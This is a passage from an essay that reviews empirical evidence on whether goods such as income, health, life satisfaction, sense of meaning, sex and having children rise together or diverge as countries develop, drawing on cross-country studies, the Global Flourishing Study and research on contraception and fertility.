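The development economist Lant Pritchett tested a much wider range of goods in *National Development Delivers* (2021). He used the Social Progress Index, which deliberately excludes income and consumption. It averages 12 components built from dozens of indicators, including child deaths, access to electricity, homicide, women's schooling and freedom of religion. Pritchett compared the index with GDP per person, state capability (how well officials carry out their tasks) and a country's accumulated experience of democracy. Together these three measures account for 90 per cent of the variation in the index across 145 countries. A country's predicted score rises from 32 to 64 out of 100 when it moves from the average of the bottom third of countries to the average of the middle third on all three measures.

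Some of this correlation is also built in, because the index and Pritchett's measures overlap. Both the index and his measure of state capability include corruption, and his measure of democracy overlaps with the index's coverage of political rights. But the three measures still account for 87 per cent of the variation in the part of the index that covers basic needs (nutrition and medical care, water and sanitation, shelter, and personal safety), where there is little overlap.

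Pritchett calls national development "empirically necessary" and "empirically sufficient" for wellbeing, meaning that no country with low development has a high wellbeing score and no country with high development has a low one. For example, no country has matched Argentina's score without at least Argentina's level of development. Pritchett (2024) found the same pattern for GDP and basic needs, with one exception among the rich countries. According to Pritchett (2025), the highest-income countries are still near the top in state capability, social progress and self-reported happiness.

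This evidence covers only conditions that countries have actually reached. No country combines great wealth with mass illiteracy, but perhaps only because people who can afford schools want them. A government with Denmark's resources and no interest in educating children could presumably produce that combination with present technology. The absence of such countries is therefore strong evidence that societies with ordinary aims get wealth and other goods such as literacy together, but only weak evidence that societies with different aims would.

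The effect of income also fades as countries get richer. With state capability and democracy held constant, a 1 per cent higher income is associated with a score about 0.26 per cent higher when GDP per person is around 7,500 dollars (adjusted for differences in prices). By about 25,000 dollars the effect is zero, though the data provide little information about the exact shape of the curve above that level. The curve flattens partly because many indicators have a ceiling, and a country where nearly every child already survives and learns to read cannot improve much. Income then diverges from child survival in the technical sense that one rises and the other does not, but this leaves nobody worse off.

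Ceilings do not explain everything. Personal rights, inclusion of minorities, environmental quality and physical safety have much weaker links with national development than nutrition or schooling do. Pritchett found that economic growth made no difference to physical safety.

### What happens as a country grows

Comparing rich countries with poor ones doesn't reliably show what happens as a single country grows. In *Life during Growth* (1999), the economist William Easterly studied 81 indicators in 1960, 1970, 1980 and 1990, covering health, education, rights, war, transport and communications, inequality, and "bads" such as crime and pollution. He tested whether income had a statistically significant, positive effect on each indicator, and whether that effect was more important than changes that happened over time in all countries, whatever their income. The results depended heavily on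 the method.

He first compared *levels*, asking whether countries with higher incomes also had better scores. They did on 32 of the 81 indicators. But a third factor may be responsible for both. A country that has had honest courts for two centuries may be both rich and safe because of them, and a comparison of levels would lead us to attribute the safety to income.

*Country fixed effects* deal with this by testing whether a country does better than its own average in years when its income is above its own average. This removes the effect of anything permanent about the country, such as its climate or old institutions. The number of indicators that passed fell to 10 of 81.

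Easterly's most demanding method combined *first differences* with *instrumental variables*. First differences relate the change in an indicator between two dates to the change in income over the same period. Instrumental variables are factors that should affect the indicator only through income, and they help rule out reverse causation, as when healthier people earn more. Only 6 of 69 indicators passed this test.

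The numbers shrink partly because the stricter methods remove spurious links, but those methods also discard information. The income gap between Malawi and France is enormous, while either country's income changes only modestly over ten years. Measurement errors and chance events therefore make up a larger share of the changes than of the levels, which can easily make a real effect too faint to detect.

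The test is also harder to pass than it sounds, as figures from Kenny (2005), in *Why Are We Worried About Income?*, make clear. Charles Kenny, an economist then at the World Bank, estimated how life expectancy varied with income across countries at different dates. For 1999 his result was roughly

life expectancy = 8 × log(income) + 0.3.

This formula predicts a life expectancy of 46 years for a country with an income of 300 dollars per person and 83 years for one with 30,000, a difference of 37 years. If the poorer country grew by 2 per cent a year for a decade, its predicted life expectancy would rise by only about 1.6 years. At a constant income of 300 dollars, predicted life expectancy rose from 33 years in 1950 to 46 in 1999, or about 2.6 years a decade. In this example, life expectancy rises more with the passage of time than with growth, and it would fail Easterly's test, even though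 people live much longer in rich countries than in poor ones.

An indicator could fail the strictest test because income helped it less than worldwide progress did, because the data were too noisy, or because income did nothing for it. The 63 failures therefore should not be counted as 63 cases in which income and another good diverged. Only calorie intake, protein intake and telephones, all things that households spend money on, passed under all three methods, according to *Modern Economic Growth and Quality of Life* (Easterlin and Angelescu, 2007). Easterly's results show that most other goods are only weakly linked to a country's own growth, not that growth deprives people of them.

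### Shared progress and long delays

Easterly suggested two reasons why growth might matter more than his results imply. Its benefits may arrive after long and variable delays, or they may come from growth in the world economy rather than in a country's own. His example is antibiotics, which may have lengthened lives almost everywhere, including in countries whose economies had stagnated.

Kenny's evidence supports the second explanation. He looked at 22 indicators of health, education, rights, infrastructure and social conditions. On each of his measures, at least 85 per cent of the indicators other than income were converging across countries, while incomes showed no strong convergence. Deaths in war were one of the exceptions. Achieving a given life expectancy in 1999 took about a tenth of the income it had taken in 1870. Kenny also lists five countries whose income per person fell between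 1950 and 1990: Angola, Bolivia, Cuba, Mozambique and Nicaragua. Life expectancy rose in all of them, by 9 to 22 years. The Indian state of Kerala had a life expectancy of 72 with an income below 300 dollars per person.

People can gain years of life while their country gets poorer, so health does not depend entirely on a country's own income. This is consistent with Pritchett's finding that the most developed countries have the best scores. Richer countries usually do better at any given date, but the level of health a poor country can reach keeps rising.

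Kenny's figures are also consistent with the idea that goods rise together as capability grows. A cheap vaccine expands what every country could achieve, whether or not its GDP changes. National income measures one country's purchasing power, so it misses much of this. If we think of capability as what people know how to do, the figures show health and capability rising together, though income did not keep up in some places.

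Over longer periods, some improvements lag behind income. Easterlin and Angelescu studied when different indicators began to improve quickly in seven countries. They reason that if growth were the main cause, the improvements should begin at about the same time as rapid growth. Consumption and urbanization did begin to rise quickly at about that time. But life expectancy typically turned upwards well after income, and schooling was well advanced in most of the countries before rapid growth began. All seven also had a legislature with some real power by then. In much of East Asia and North Africa, by contrast, economies grew quickly in the late twentieth century with hardly any effective legislature, and no clear movement towards democracy followed.

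Britain is the most instructive of the seven. Modern economic growth began in north-western Europe in the late eighteenth century, but British life expectancy did not rise sharply until about 1871, partly because growth drew people into crowded towns where they were more exposed to infection. The remedy came from better sanitation and the germ theory of disease, which governments applied through public health systems. Easterlin and Angelescu take this as evidence that growth does not automatically improve health. It also fits the moderate version of the claim, that goods separate at ordinary levels of capability but people can bring them back together. Britain improved its people's health without giving up its industry, but doing so took generations and depended on discoveries that nobody had made when the problem began. A Briton in 1830 could not have said that the problem was correctable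 with the means then available.

### Goods that do not follow income

Economic historians traced many of these goods back to 1820 in *How Was Life?*, a 2014 report for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The report covers 25 large countries and ten dimensions, including real wages, height, education, life expectancy, personal security and environmental quality. Countries usually differ less in the other dimensions than in income, which fits Kenny's results. A second volume added working hours and biodiversity loss, among other things.

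The second volume, OECD's *How Was Life?* (2021), also shows why one correlation cannot describe a whole history. In the earliest period it examines for wealth inequality, that inequality increased with GDP per person among countries below 8,000 dollars and decreased with it among countries above. In the 1950s and 1970s the relationship was slightly negative for most countries and positive only for the richest, though there were few observations at either extreme. These changes of sign resemble the changes of regime behind extremal Goodhart, but they have already happened, at income levels that many countries passed long ago.

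Homicide, habitat loss and emissions fit the optimistic picture worst. Homicide is one of the indicators in Pritchett's safety component, which did not improve with growth. His environmental component, which covers habitat protection, air pollution and greenhouse gases, also had one of the weakest links with development. By contrast, Easterlin and Angelescu found that carbon dioxide emissions rise strongly with GDP per person, with little sign of levelling off in rich countries. There is some evidence that local air pollution worsens as countries industrialise and improves later.

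Smoking shows how such a relationship can reverse. Cigarette consumption per person in the United States rose nearly eightyfold between 1900 and the early 1960s, as incomes grew and manufacturers produced a new product. It then fell by half by 2000, after researchers established that smoking damaged health and governments publicised the finding. Men in richer countries are now slightly less likely to smoke than men in poorer ones, whereas data from the 1960s would have shown the opposite. For several decades higher incomes helped people buy something that shortened their lives, but they did not have to become poorer to smoke less.

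### What more income costs

None of the evidence so far shows that people must give up health, schooling or safety to have more income. Botswana's terrible loss of life expectancy came from the AIDS epidemic, not from its economic growth. Jones and Klenow, citing the economist Alwyn Young, note that AIDS may have raised output per worker by leaving fewer workers to share the same machines and buildings. If so, the deaths pushed up a measure of prosperity. But that is a reason to be careful with the measure, since nobody would choose an epidemic to make a society better off.

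Leisure is a better candidate for a good that conflicts with income, because anyone who takes an extra hour off work gives up what they would have produced in it. Yet across the 13 countries in the household surveys, people in richer countries tend to work fewer hours, with a correlation between hours and log income of about −0.66. Productivity is the shared cause. When it rises, people can have more output and more free time, which hides the choice between them.

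The choice is visible among countries at similar levels of development. Between 1980 and 2007, annual hours worked per person rose from 771 to 836 in the United States and fell from 723 to 613 in France. French income grew more slowly, at 1.6 per cent a year against 2.1, though hours are only one of the possible reasons. In Singapore, people worked an average of 1,251 hours in 2007. GDP per person was 117 per cent of the American level, but consumption-equivalent welfare was only 57 per cent, mostly because Singapore consumed only 43 per cent of its output. Much of the rest was investment, which postpones consumption more than it reduces it. Long hours explain a smaller part of the gap, equivalent to losing about 16 per cent of consumption.

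So, at the margin, more income means less leisure. The loss of leisure is fairly mild, and a country that regrets it can reverse it by working less, as the French did. People have faced this trade-off for as long as they have worked, so it does not depend on reaching some future level of technology. Greater productivity has usually made it easier to have plenty of both.

Carbon emissions are the more serious case. As long as an economy runs on fossil fuels, more consumption brings more warming, and people would miss a stable climate. On the strong version of the claim, no technology now in use lets a population keep gaining one good while losing another. Fossil fuels come closer to refuting this than anything else in the record on national income. But the conflict between consumption and a stable climate depends on the energy source, and cleaner sources weaken it. Whether the damage counts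 as correctable depends on how quickly people adopt cleaner sources and how much of the warming they can undo.

Comparisons between countries are badly suited to detecting the loss of a good that all countries share. A country's emissions warm the whole planet, so the countries that burn the most fuel do not end up with the worst climates. Consumption, health and schooling could all rise with income in every country while the world lost a good that those correlations leave out.

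## Life satisfaction, good feeling and a sense of meaning

Income and life expectancy do not show how people feel about their lives, so researchers ask people to rate their life as a whole (a *life evaluation*), to say how happy they usually feel, or to say whether they think their life has meaning. Alexander's Finn and Costa Rican each had more of one of these goods and less of another. In surveys, whether such goods go together depends on whether one compares people within a country or one country with another.

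### People in the same country

The Global Flourishing Study is a survey that follows the same people for several years. VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues (2025) report its first wave in *The Global Flourishing Study*. The polling company Gallup questioned 202,898 adults in 22 countries, mostly in 2023, and chose each country's sample to represent its adult population. The study's flourishing index is the average of each person's answers, on a scale from 0 to 10, to twelve of the questions. Two questions each cover happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security.

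Within countries, life satisfaction, happiness and a sense of meaning tend to go together. Lomas, Koga and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring associations of three evaluative subjective wellbeing measures*, calculated the correlations in each country and then pooled them. Life satisfaction correlates at 0.69 with usual happiness, 0.61 with feeling that one's activities are worthwhile, 0.49 with mental health and 0.42 with understanding one's purpose in life. All 12 items correlate positively with one another. The weakest correlation, 0.13, is between freedom from money worries and being able to give up some happiness now for more later.

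Researchers often summarise how well a set of questions hangs together with *coefficient alpha*. If there are k questions and the average correlation between them is r, then in its standardised form

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Alpha is 0 when the answers are unrelated and 1 when they agree perfectly. For the 12-item index, VanderWeele and colleagues found values between 0.77 in Kenya and 0.96 in Hong Kong. A high alpha does not necessarily mean the answers agree closely, because alpha also rises with the number of questions. In Egypt the average correlation between items is only 0.22, so one answer typically accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in another, yet 12 such questions give an alpha of nearly 0.8. The goods still tend to occur together in Egypt, but much less strongly than in Hong Kong, where the average correlation is 0.67.

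These averages come from *The psychometric network of individual flourishing across nationally representative samples* (Zambelli, Tse and colleagues, 2025), which also maps the direct links between the items. Happiness and meaning might be correlated only because good relationships increase both, so Zambelli and colleagues calculated *partial correlations*, which measure how far two answers still vary together among people who gave the same answers to the other ten questions. Most of the links remained positive, though their strength varied considerably between countries, especially among life satisfaction, happiness and mental health. If people commonly had to give up one of these goods to get another, more negative links should have appeared. Partial correlations also remove some of the agreement that arises because some people pick high numbers whatever the question.

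The goods do not always go together within a country. Older people rate their physical health lower than younger people do, but on average they report a stronger sense of purpose. *Analytic methodology for demographic variation analyses for wave 1*, a methods paper from the same study, gives average purpose scores of 7.33 for people aged 18 to 24 and 7.88 for those aged 80 or over. Both differences may reflect ageing or having been born earlier, so they do not imply that poor health gives people a sense of purpose.

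### Rich countries and poor countries

Indonesia had the highest average on the flourishing index, at 8.10, and Japan the lowest, at 5.89. Israel, the Philippines and Mexico followed Indonesia, while Turkey and the United Kingdom were just above Japan. The United States and Sweden were in the middle, at about 7.1. According to Harvard Chan School's *Measuring a life well lived*, countries with higher GDP per person tend to score slightly lower on the index. The published averages imply a correlation of about −0.3.

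The separate questions differ much more. One of them, Cantril's ladder, asks people to imagine a ladder with their best possible life at the top and their worst at the bottom, and to say which step they are on. The *World Happiness Report* ranks countries by their average answer. Lomas and colleagues found a correlation of 0.58 between that average and GDP per person. The correlation with GDP per person was 0.05 for life satisfaction and −0.08 for usual happiness, both indistinguishable from zero.

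People in richer countries report less meaning in life on average. VanderWeele and colleagues call this relationship particularly striking, but they do not claim that economic growth reduces meaning. Across the published country averages, the correlation between GDP per person and agreement with "I understand my purpose in life" is −0.73. A country that is 50,000 dollars per person richer than another scores on average about 0.9 points higher on the ladder and 1.1 points lower on purpose.

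| | GDP per person (dollars, adjusted for prices) | Ladder | Life satisfaction | Usual happiness | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 6,300 | 5.51 | 5.97 | 7.27 | 8.51 |
| Indonesia | 15,600 | 6.97 | 7.99 | 8.04 | 8.87 |
| Mexico | 25,600 | 7.10 | 7.85 | 7.79 | 8.44 |
| Japan | 50,200 | 5.90 | 6.03 | 6.22 | 5.67 |
| Israel | 53,400 | 7.33 | 7.47 | 7.76 | 8.44 |
| Sweden | 70,200 | 7.20 | 7.09 | 7.03 | 6.65 |
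| United States | 81,700 | 6.94 | 6.86 | 7.01 | 6.99 |

Kenyans place themselves low on the ladder but report a strong sense of purpose, while Swedes place themselves high and report a weaker one. Israel, however, has the highest ladder score of all 22 countries and a purpose score close to Kenya's. It scores almost 2.8 points higher on purpose than Japan, which has a similar income, and that gap is far larger than the typical difference between a rich country and a poor one. So a country can be rich without the weak sense of purpose found in many other rich countries.

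### How both patterns can hold

Two goods can be positively correlated within every country but negatively correlated between countries. Suppose three people in each of three countries rate their lives and their sense of meaning.

| | Life rating | Meaning | Country averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor country | 3, 4, 5 | 7, 8, 9 | 4 and 8 |
| Middle-income country | 5, 6, 7 | 6, 7, 8 | 6 and 7 |
| Rich country | 7, 8, 9 | 5, 6, 7 | 8 and 6 |

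Within each country, the person with the highest life rating also finds the most meaning, and the correlation between the two is 1. Across the country averages, the correlation is −1. Pooling all nine people into a single sample gives a correlation of about −0.32.

The two correlations can differ because they have different causes. Within a country, a happy marriage or good health may improve both a person's life rating and their sense of meaning. Between countries, something that affects everyone, such as national wealth or religion, may raise one average and lower the other. A Swede therefore has no reason to think that a more satisfying life must be a less meaningful one. It would also be a mistake to conclude, from the fact that satisfied individuals find more meaning, that a whole society will find more as it grows richer.

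In the toy example, most of the variation in life ratings is between countries. In the real data, Lomas and colleagues estimate that country differences account for only about 10 per cent of the variation in ladder scores, 8 per cent in life satisfaction and 6 per cent in happiness. A person's own circumstances and temperament matter far more than their country's average.

The comparison between countries matters more for the claim about human values, because national income is a rough measure of what a society can do. It suggests that people in more capable societies have less of one thing they value, a sense of meaning. Israel's scores, however, suggest that income and meaning are compatible.

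### The earlier result and the choice of question

The psychologists Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener found a similar pattern before the Global Flourishing Study began. In Gallup's 2007 data from 132 countries, they found a correlation of −0.33 between national averages for meaning and life satisfaction. *Perceived meaning of life and satisfaction with life* (Sameer, Eid and Veenhoven, 2023), which describes their result, reviews 171 findings and reports an average correlation of 0.36 among individuals.

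But Oishi and Diener measured satisfaction by asking people to place their life between the worst and the best possible, as Cantril's ladder does. In the Global Flourishing Study, the correlation between a country's average ladder score and its average sense of purpose is −0.09. When the question about life satisfaction is used instead of the ladder, the correlation is 0.36. With only 22 countries, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are wide, at about −0.5 to 0.3 and −0.1 to 0.7 respectively. The newer data therefore don't confirm that people in more satisfied countries have less sense of meaning, though there is better evidence that people in richer countries do.

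Padgett, Felton and colleagues (2026), in *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril's Ladder*, tested which of the two questions better reflects the rest of a person's wellbeing by correlating each with the other 11 items in the index. Life satisfaction had the higher average correlation in all 22 countries, by about 0.03 in Israel and 0.13 in the Philippines. Padgett and colleagues suggest that surveys which can ask only one question should ask about life satisfaction. This would probably lower Sweden's standing in world rankings and raise Indonesia's.

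A common explanation is that the image of a ladder makes people think of money and status. The results fit this only partly. Padgett and colleagues expected the ladder to be more closely linked to financial security, but life satisfaction had the closer link in 14 of the 22 countries. The survey also reminded people of the ladder before the questions about satisfaction and the other items, so the image alone can't explain the difference. Question order may matter too, since the ladder came first in the annual questionnaire, and happiness and life satisfaction came a little later, next to each other.

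Their test is a reasonable way to find a good one-question summary, but a poor way to choose a measure for studying whether goods diverge. Anyone who prefers the question whose answers best match the answers to all the others will tend to find that goods go together. The ladder may be a worse summary of a life and still measure something people want, such as being able to live the life they have imagined.

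### Answering styles, few countries and religion

People in different cultures may use a 0-to-10 scale differently. If Japanese respondents avoid high numbers, their average will be low however they feel. VanderWeele and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because Japan also scores low on questions with only two possible answers. A general habit of picking high or low numbers also can't easily explain why ladder scores rise with income while purpose scores fall, since it would move both in the same direction. A problem with one question could explain the difference. For example, the word for "purpose" may suggest a religious calling in one language and a career plan in another.

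*Coordinated outcome-wide analytic methodology for multi-wave analyses of the global flourishing study* (Padgett, Felton and colleagues, 2026) reports a statistical test of this problem. Answers are fully comparable only if people with the same underlying wellbeing would give the same answers in every country. The index met this condition only in part. At least one feature of the measurement differed for every country, with no clear pattern. The overall alpha in the second wave was 0.88, which shows that answers to the index's questions were consistent with one another, but not that they meant the same thing in every country. Small differences between countries are therefore unreliable, though the gap of more than 2 points between Indonesia's and Sweden's scores for purpose is less in doubt.

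The sample is also small, at 22 countries, and was not chosen at random. None of the countries is low-income by the World Bank's definition, though Tanzania comes close. The correlation of −0.73 between income and purpose has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.44 to −0.88, so its sign is unlikely to be due to chance. Leaving out Japan, which has an extreme score, strengthens the correlation to about −0.81. However, countries that share a language or a religion are not independent cases, and the interval does not account for that.

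Religion is the most plausible explanation of the pattern. People who attend services more than once a week average 8.49 for purpose, compared with 7.19 for those who never attend, and richer countries are usually less religious. According to Sameer and colleagues, Oishi and Diener found that average religiousness accounted for the link between a country's economic development and its people's sense of meaning. VanderWeele and colleagues also think it quite possible that declining religiosity explains much of the pattern. Sameer and colleagues suggest that hardship may make people look for meaning, and that religions help supply it.

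If religion is the explanation, wealth need not reduce meaning directly, and a rich country that stayed religious might keep both. But income and meaning would still diverge if societies tend to become less religious as they grow richer and nothing else gives people as strong a sense of purpose.

To establish this, someone would have to follow countries as they grew richer. *Cohort update* (Padgett, Cowden and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study's second data release added mainland China, so the countries covered now have about two-thirds of the world's population. But the first two waves are only about 14 months apart on average, and only 62 per cent of participants took part in both (23.5 per cent in Hong Kong). The full study, planned to last five years, can show whether people who become more satisfied also find more meaning, but it is too short to show how several decades of growth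 change a country. For now, the data on meaning weaken the strong version of the claim but do not refute it.

### The Easterlin paradox

Researchers have long records of happiness. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin noticed that Americans had become much richer without becoming clearly more satisfied. The *Easterlin paradox*, as this became known, is that richer people tend to be happier than poorer ones at any given time, yet economic growth does not seem to make a society happier over the long run.

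One common explanation is that people may care about how their income compares with their neighbours', so growth that makes everyone richer does not make them more satisfied. Another is that people may get used to better conditions and return to their earlier level of satisfaction. In either case, happiness would not rise with income, but it would not fall either.

*Economic development and emotional well-being* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Gärling, 2026) reviews the dispute and adds new evidence. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers found that wellbeing rises with income among individuals, among countries and over time, and found no point at which the rise stops. Easterlin and Kelsey O'Connor replied with data from ten European countries from the early 1980s to 2018. They found no statistically significant relationship between long-run growth and happiness, and the generosity of the welfare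 state explained the trends better. Stefano Bartolini and Francesco Sarracino found a stronger link between growth and happiness over short periods than over longer ones.

Until recently the evidence also suggested that income improved people's judgements of their lives much more than their feelings. Diener and colleagues found that national income had a correlation of 0.78 with life ratings in Gallup's data, but only 0.29 with positive feelings and −0.04 with negative ones. Fors Connolly and colleagues suspected that the questions about feelings produced this gap. Gallup had asked yes-or-no questions about the previous day, such as whether people had smiled or laughed a lot, and one day is a poor guide to someone's usual mood.

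They used the European Social Survey instead, which asks how often during the past week people felt happy, enjoyed life, felt sad or felt depressed. Their data cover 33 countries and four survey rounds between 2006 and 2023. Across countries, national income correlated at 0.85 with emotional wellbeing and 0.75 with life satisfaction. Both also tended to be higher when a country's income was above its own average for the period. By these estimates, doubling a country's income would go with a rise of about 0.6 points in emotional wellbeing and 0.9 in life satisfaction, each on a scale from 0 to 10.

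In the Global Flourishing Study, by contrast, life satisfaction had almost no correlation with income, probably mainly because of the choice of countries. Life satisfaction is higher in rich European countries than in poor ones, but Mexico and Indonesia score higher than nearly all of Europe.

The European results count against the view that growth affects only how people judge their lives, but they don't settle the paradox, which is about the long run. The period includes the financial crisis of 2008 and the pandemic, so some of the link may reflect distress during recessions and relief as economies recovered. Incomes fell in 15 of the 64 intervals between rounds, and life satisfaction seemed to respond more strongly to falls than to rises, though Fors Connolly and colleagues consider this result only suggestive. In Denmark, Norway and the United Kingdom, the link over time was negative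 or close to zero. Incomes and happiness usually rise together over a few years, at least in Europe, but whether they do so over several decades is still in dispute.

### When people choose something other than happiness

A weaker sense of meaning in rich countries would matter little if people valued meaning only because it made them happy. We can test this by asking whether they would ever choose to be less happy. In 2012 the economists Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones gave Americans hypothetical choices, such as one between a well-paid job that left little time for sleep and a lower-paid job that allowed more. They asked people which option would make them happier and which they would choose. The answers agreed in roughly four cases out of five. In the rest, people chose the option they expected to make them less happy. The effects they expected on their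 sense of purpose, control over their lives, social status and families' happiness helped to explain these choices.

The choices were hypothetical, and people may say they would choose what sounds admirable. Still, the result fits the view that happiness usually accompanies the other things people want but is not the only thing they want. It also shows that people can recognise a choice between these goods in ordinary life, without any new technology.

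Outside rich Western countries, happiness may have an even smaller place among people's aims. In *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living*, Krys, Kostoula and colleagues (2024) reanalysed data from 61 countries on how satisfied people would ideally like to be, and concluded that the ideal of being as happy as possible is especially typical of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. People elsewhere may prefer a moderate level of happiness and give more weight to meaning, harmony or spirituality. If so, differences between countries may come partly from what people pursue, not only from what their wealth allows.

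It is harder to say how much people in rich countries miss the meaning they lack. In a Dutch survey that Sameer and colleagues cite, a fifth of respondents agreed that the meaning of life did not interest them very much. Their average life satisfaction was 7.47 out of 10, only slightly lower than other respondents'. These people apparently think they have lost little, which would make the separation mild. But they may never have had a strong sense of meaning to lose, and people who have lost interest in a good are poorly placed to judge its value.

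## Sex and having children

For most of history, a young couple who had sex regularly usually had children, and a couple who wanted to conceive had to have sex. Contraceptives let people have sex without conceiving, and in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, lets them conceive without sex. The cause of the separation is clearer here than in surveys of wellbeing, which can show that two goods have separated without showing why. People value both sex and children, and neither is merely a proxy for the other, so the pair is a fair test of the claim that human values separate only at capability levels we have not yet reached.

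### Small families before the pill

French birth rates fell two centuries before the pill existed. Blanc (2023), in *The Cultural Origins of the Demographic Transition in France*, dated the start of the decline to around 1760, using family trees that amateur genealogists had compiled from parish records. Less than forty years later, the average Frenchwoman had about three and a half children, while the average Englishwoman had almost six (other estimates for Britain in 1800 are closer to five). France was poorer and less literate than England, so its people did not need advanced technology to have smaller families.

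Couples relied mostly on withdrawal. Condoms, made of linen or animal gut, were expensive and uncommon. In 1778 Jean-Baptiste Moheau, an early writer on population, complained that "nature gets cheated even in the villages".

People had known about withdrawal since biblical times, so knowledge of it doesn't explain why the French took it up when they did. Blanc argues that they did so because the Catholic Church, whose clergy taught that sex was for procreation and not for pleasure, had lost much of its influence. To identify where the Church kept its influence, he uses the presence of priests who refused to swear loyalty to the revolutionary state in 1791. After 1760, but not before, people born in places with such priests had more children than people born elsewhere, so the difference was not a long-standing one.

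*Fertility and Modernity* (Spolaore and Wacziarg, 2021) found that the practice of having fewer children spread gradually from French-speaking regions to the rest of Europe between 1830 and 1970. British women had an average of 4.97 children in 1800, 3.9 in 1900 and 1.79 in 1935, according to Works in Progress' *Understanding the Baby Boom* (2023). The 1935 figure is below the replacement level of roughly 2.1 children per woman, which keeps a population stable. *Subreplacement Fertility in the West before the Baby Boom (1900-1940)* (Van Bavel, 2008) notes that many Western countries spent ten to twenty years below replacement between 1920 and 1940.

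Birth rates don't show how often couples had sex, and some couples may have kept their families small partly by abstaining. Even so, small families were possible for centuries before they became common in any large population. Couples in 1700 could already separate sex from having children, at least roughly, but religion and custom discouraged most of them from doing so. Someone who studied married couples then would have found that sex and children went together nearly everywhere, and might have wrongly concluded that nobody could separate them.

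### The pill, the law and IVF

In 1960 the US Food and Drug Administration approved the contraceptive pill, which was far more reliable than earlier methods such as condoms and so separated sex from conception much further than they had. *The Power of the Pill* (Goldin and Katz, 2002) reports that 3 per cent of women on the pill become pregnant in a year of typical use, compared with 12 per cent of those who rely on condoms. With perfect use, the figures are 0.1 and 3 per cent. If the risk stays the same every year, five years of typical use carry about a 14 per cent chance of pregnancy with the pill and 47 per cent with condoms.

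Married American women adopted the pill quickly. By 1965, 41 per cent of those under 30 who used contraception were taking it. Single women had to wait for the law to change. Until the late 1960s, no state allowed a doctor to prescribe the pill to an unmarried minor without her parents' consent, and some women got it by pretending to be engaged. By 1972 most states had lowered the age of majority to 18, and many also let younger women get the pill. In 1976, 73 per cent of single women aged 18 and 19 who had ever used contraception had taken it. Their ability to have sex without having children depended as much on decisions by legislators and judges as on the invention of the pill.

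The first IVF baby was born in 1978. Lyne (2025) reports in *Total IVF births soar to more than 13 million* an estimate of 10 to 13 million IVF births by 2018 and 13 to 17 million by 2024. The world has more than 120 million births a year, so all the IVF babies ever born equal roughly six weeks of births. In Australia, where public money helps to pay for treatment, one baby in 16 is born through IVF.

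IVF mostly helps people for whom sex has not led to a child. It also lets single women and same-sex couples, who account for about 17 per cent of treatment cycles in Australia, have children without a partner of the opposite sex. Some of them could already do this through artificial insemination. People who use IVF don't have to give up sex, and most people who can conceive through sex still do. People can therefore conceive without sex, but this has not replaced conception through sex on any large scale.

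### Marriage and careers

Contraception also affected other things people value, such as careers and marriage. Women made up 10 per cent of first-year law students in the United States in 1970 and 36 per cent in 1980. Almost half of the female college graduates born in 1950 married before 23, but fewer than 30 per cent of those born in 1957 did. Goldin and Katz argue that the pill contributed to both changes. Without the pill, a woman who began a long professional training had to abstain from sex or risk a pregnancy that could end her studies.

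To test this, Goldin and Katz used the fact that states gave young single women access to the pill in different years. Suppose the share of women who marry before 23 falls from 45 to 40 per cent in a state that changes its law, and from 45 to 42 per cent in states that do not. The change in the law would then account for two of the five percentage points. The method works only if nothing else affected marriage differently in the two groups of states at the same time. Goldin and Katz point out that California, Georgia, Mississippi and Arkansas were among the first to change, so the laws are unlikely to have simply followed the strength of local feminism.

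The sample was 60,714 college graduates born between 1935 and 1957. Access to the pill at 18 reduced the share who married before 23 by about 2 percentage points, and access by 17 by about 3. That share was 8.7 points lower among women born in the early 1950s than among those born in the 1940s, so the pill laws account for roughly a quarter to a third of the fall.

The evidence on careers is weaker, because Goldin and Katz compared successive generations of women nationwide rather than women in different states. They estimate that the pill explains 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points of a 1.7-point rise in the share of college-educated women who worked as lawyers or doctors. That seems too much, because the same generations also benefited from the revival of feminism and new laws against discrimination, and it is hard to separate these influences by comparing generations.

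In 2006 the economist Martha Bailey also used differences between state laws. She found that early access to the pill made women less likely to have a first child before 22 and increased the number in paid work.

Abortion complicates all these results. Five states legalised it in 1970 and the Supreme Court did so nationwide in 1973, just as young women were gaining access to the pill. Goldin and Katz's estimates depended on how they accounted for this. When they included each state's abortion rate, the effect of the pill laws on early marriage shrank to about 1 point and was no longer statistically significant. When they also allowed each state to follow its own long-term trend, the effect of the pill laws returned and that of abortion disappeared.

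Myers (2012), in *Power of the pill or power of abortion?*, objected that earlier studies had classified the state laws inconsistently and had not properly accounted for young women's confidential access to abortion. Her published results, in *The Power of Abortion Policy* (2017), suggest that the pill fuelled the change in sexual behaviour, but that it was abortion that let large numbers of women delay marriage and motherhood. Goldin and Katz's own estimates were very sensitive to how they treated abortion, so Myers's conclusion about marriage is safer. The pill may still have mattered for careers. IWPR's *The Economic Effects of Contraceptive Access* notes that a young woman who knows she can decide when to have a child may plan her life differently, even if she has just as many children.

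Both the pill and abortion let people have sex without having a child, so the dispute makes little difference to whether the two goods separated. But it makes the social consequences harder to attribute to a single invention.

These technologies also loosened the link between sex and marriage. Goldin and Katz write that before the pill, young couples got engaged or made other commitments before having sex, and usually married if a pregnancy followed. With the pill, couples could delay marriage without delaying sex. In Goldin and Katz's model, men gain from this change and women gain on average, but women with poor career prospects may lose because men have more reason to prefer a wife with a good career.

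For women who wanted a profession, however, contraception made it easier to have both sex and a long training, because sex became much less likely to lead to a pregnancy that could interrupt the training. Greater capability can therefore reconcile some goods while separating others.

### Whether people still want children

The average number of children per woman worldwide fell from 5 in 1950 to 2.25 in 2024, according to *The real fertility crisis* (2025), a report by UNFPA, the United Nations agency for reproductive health. One explanation is that people now value children less. Another is that they value them as much as ever but can now weigh them against other things.

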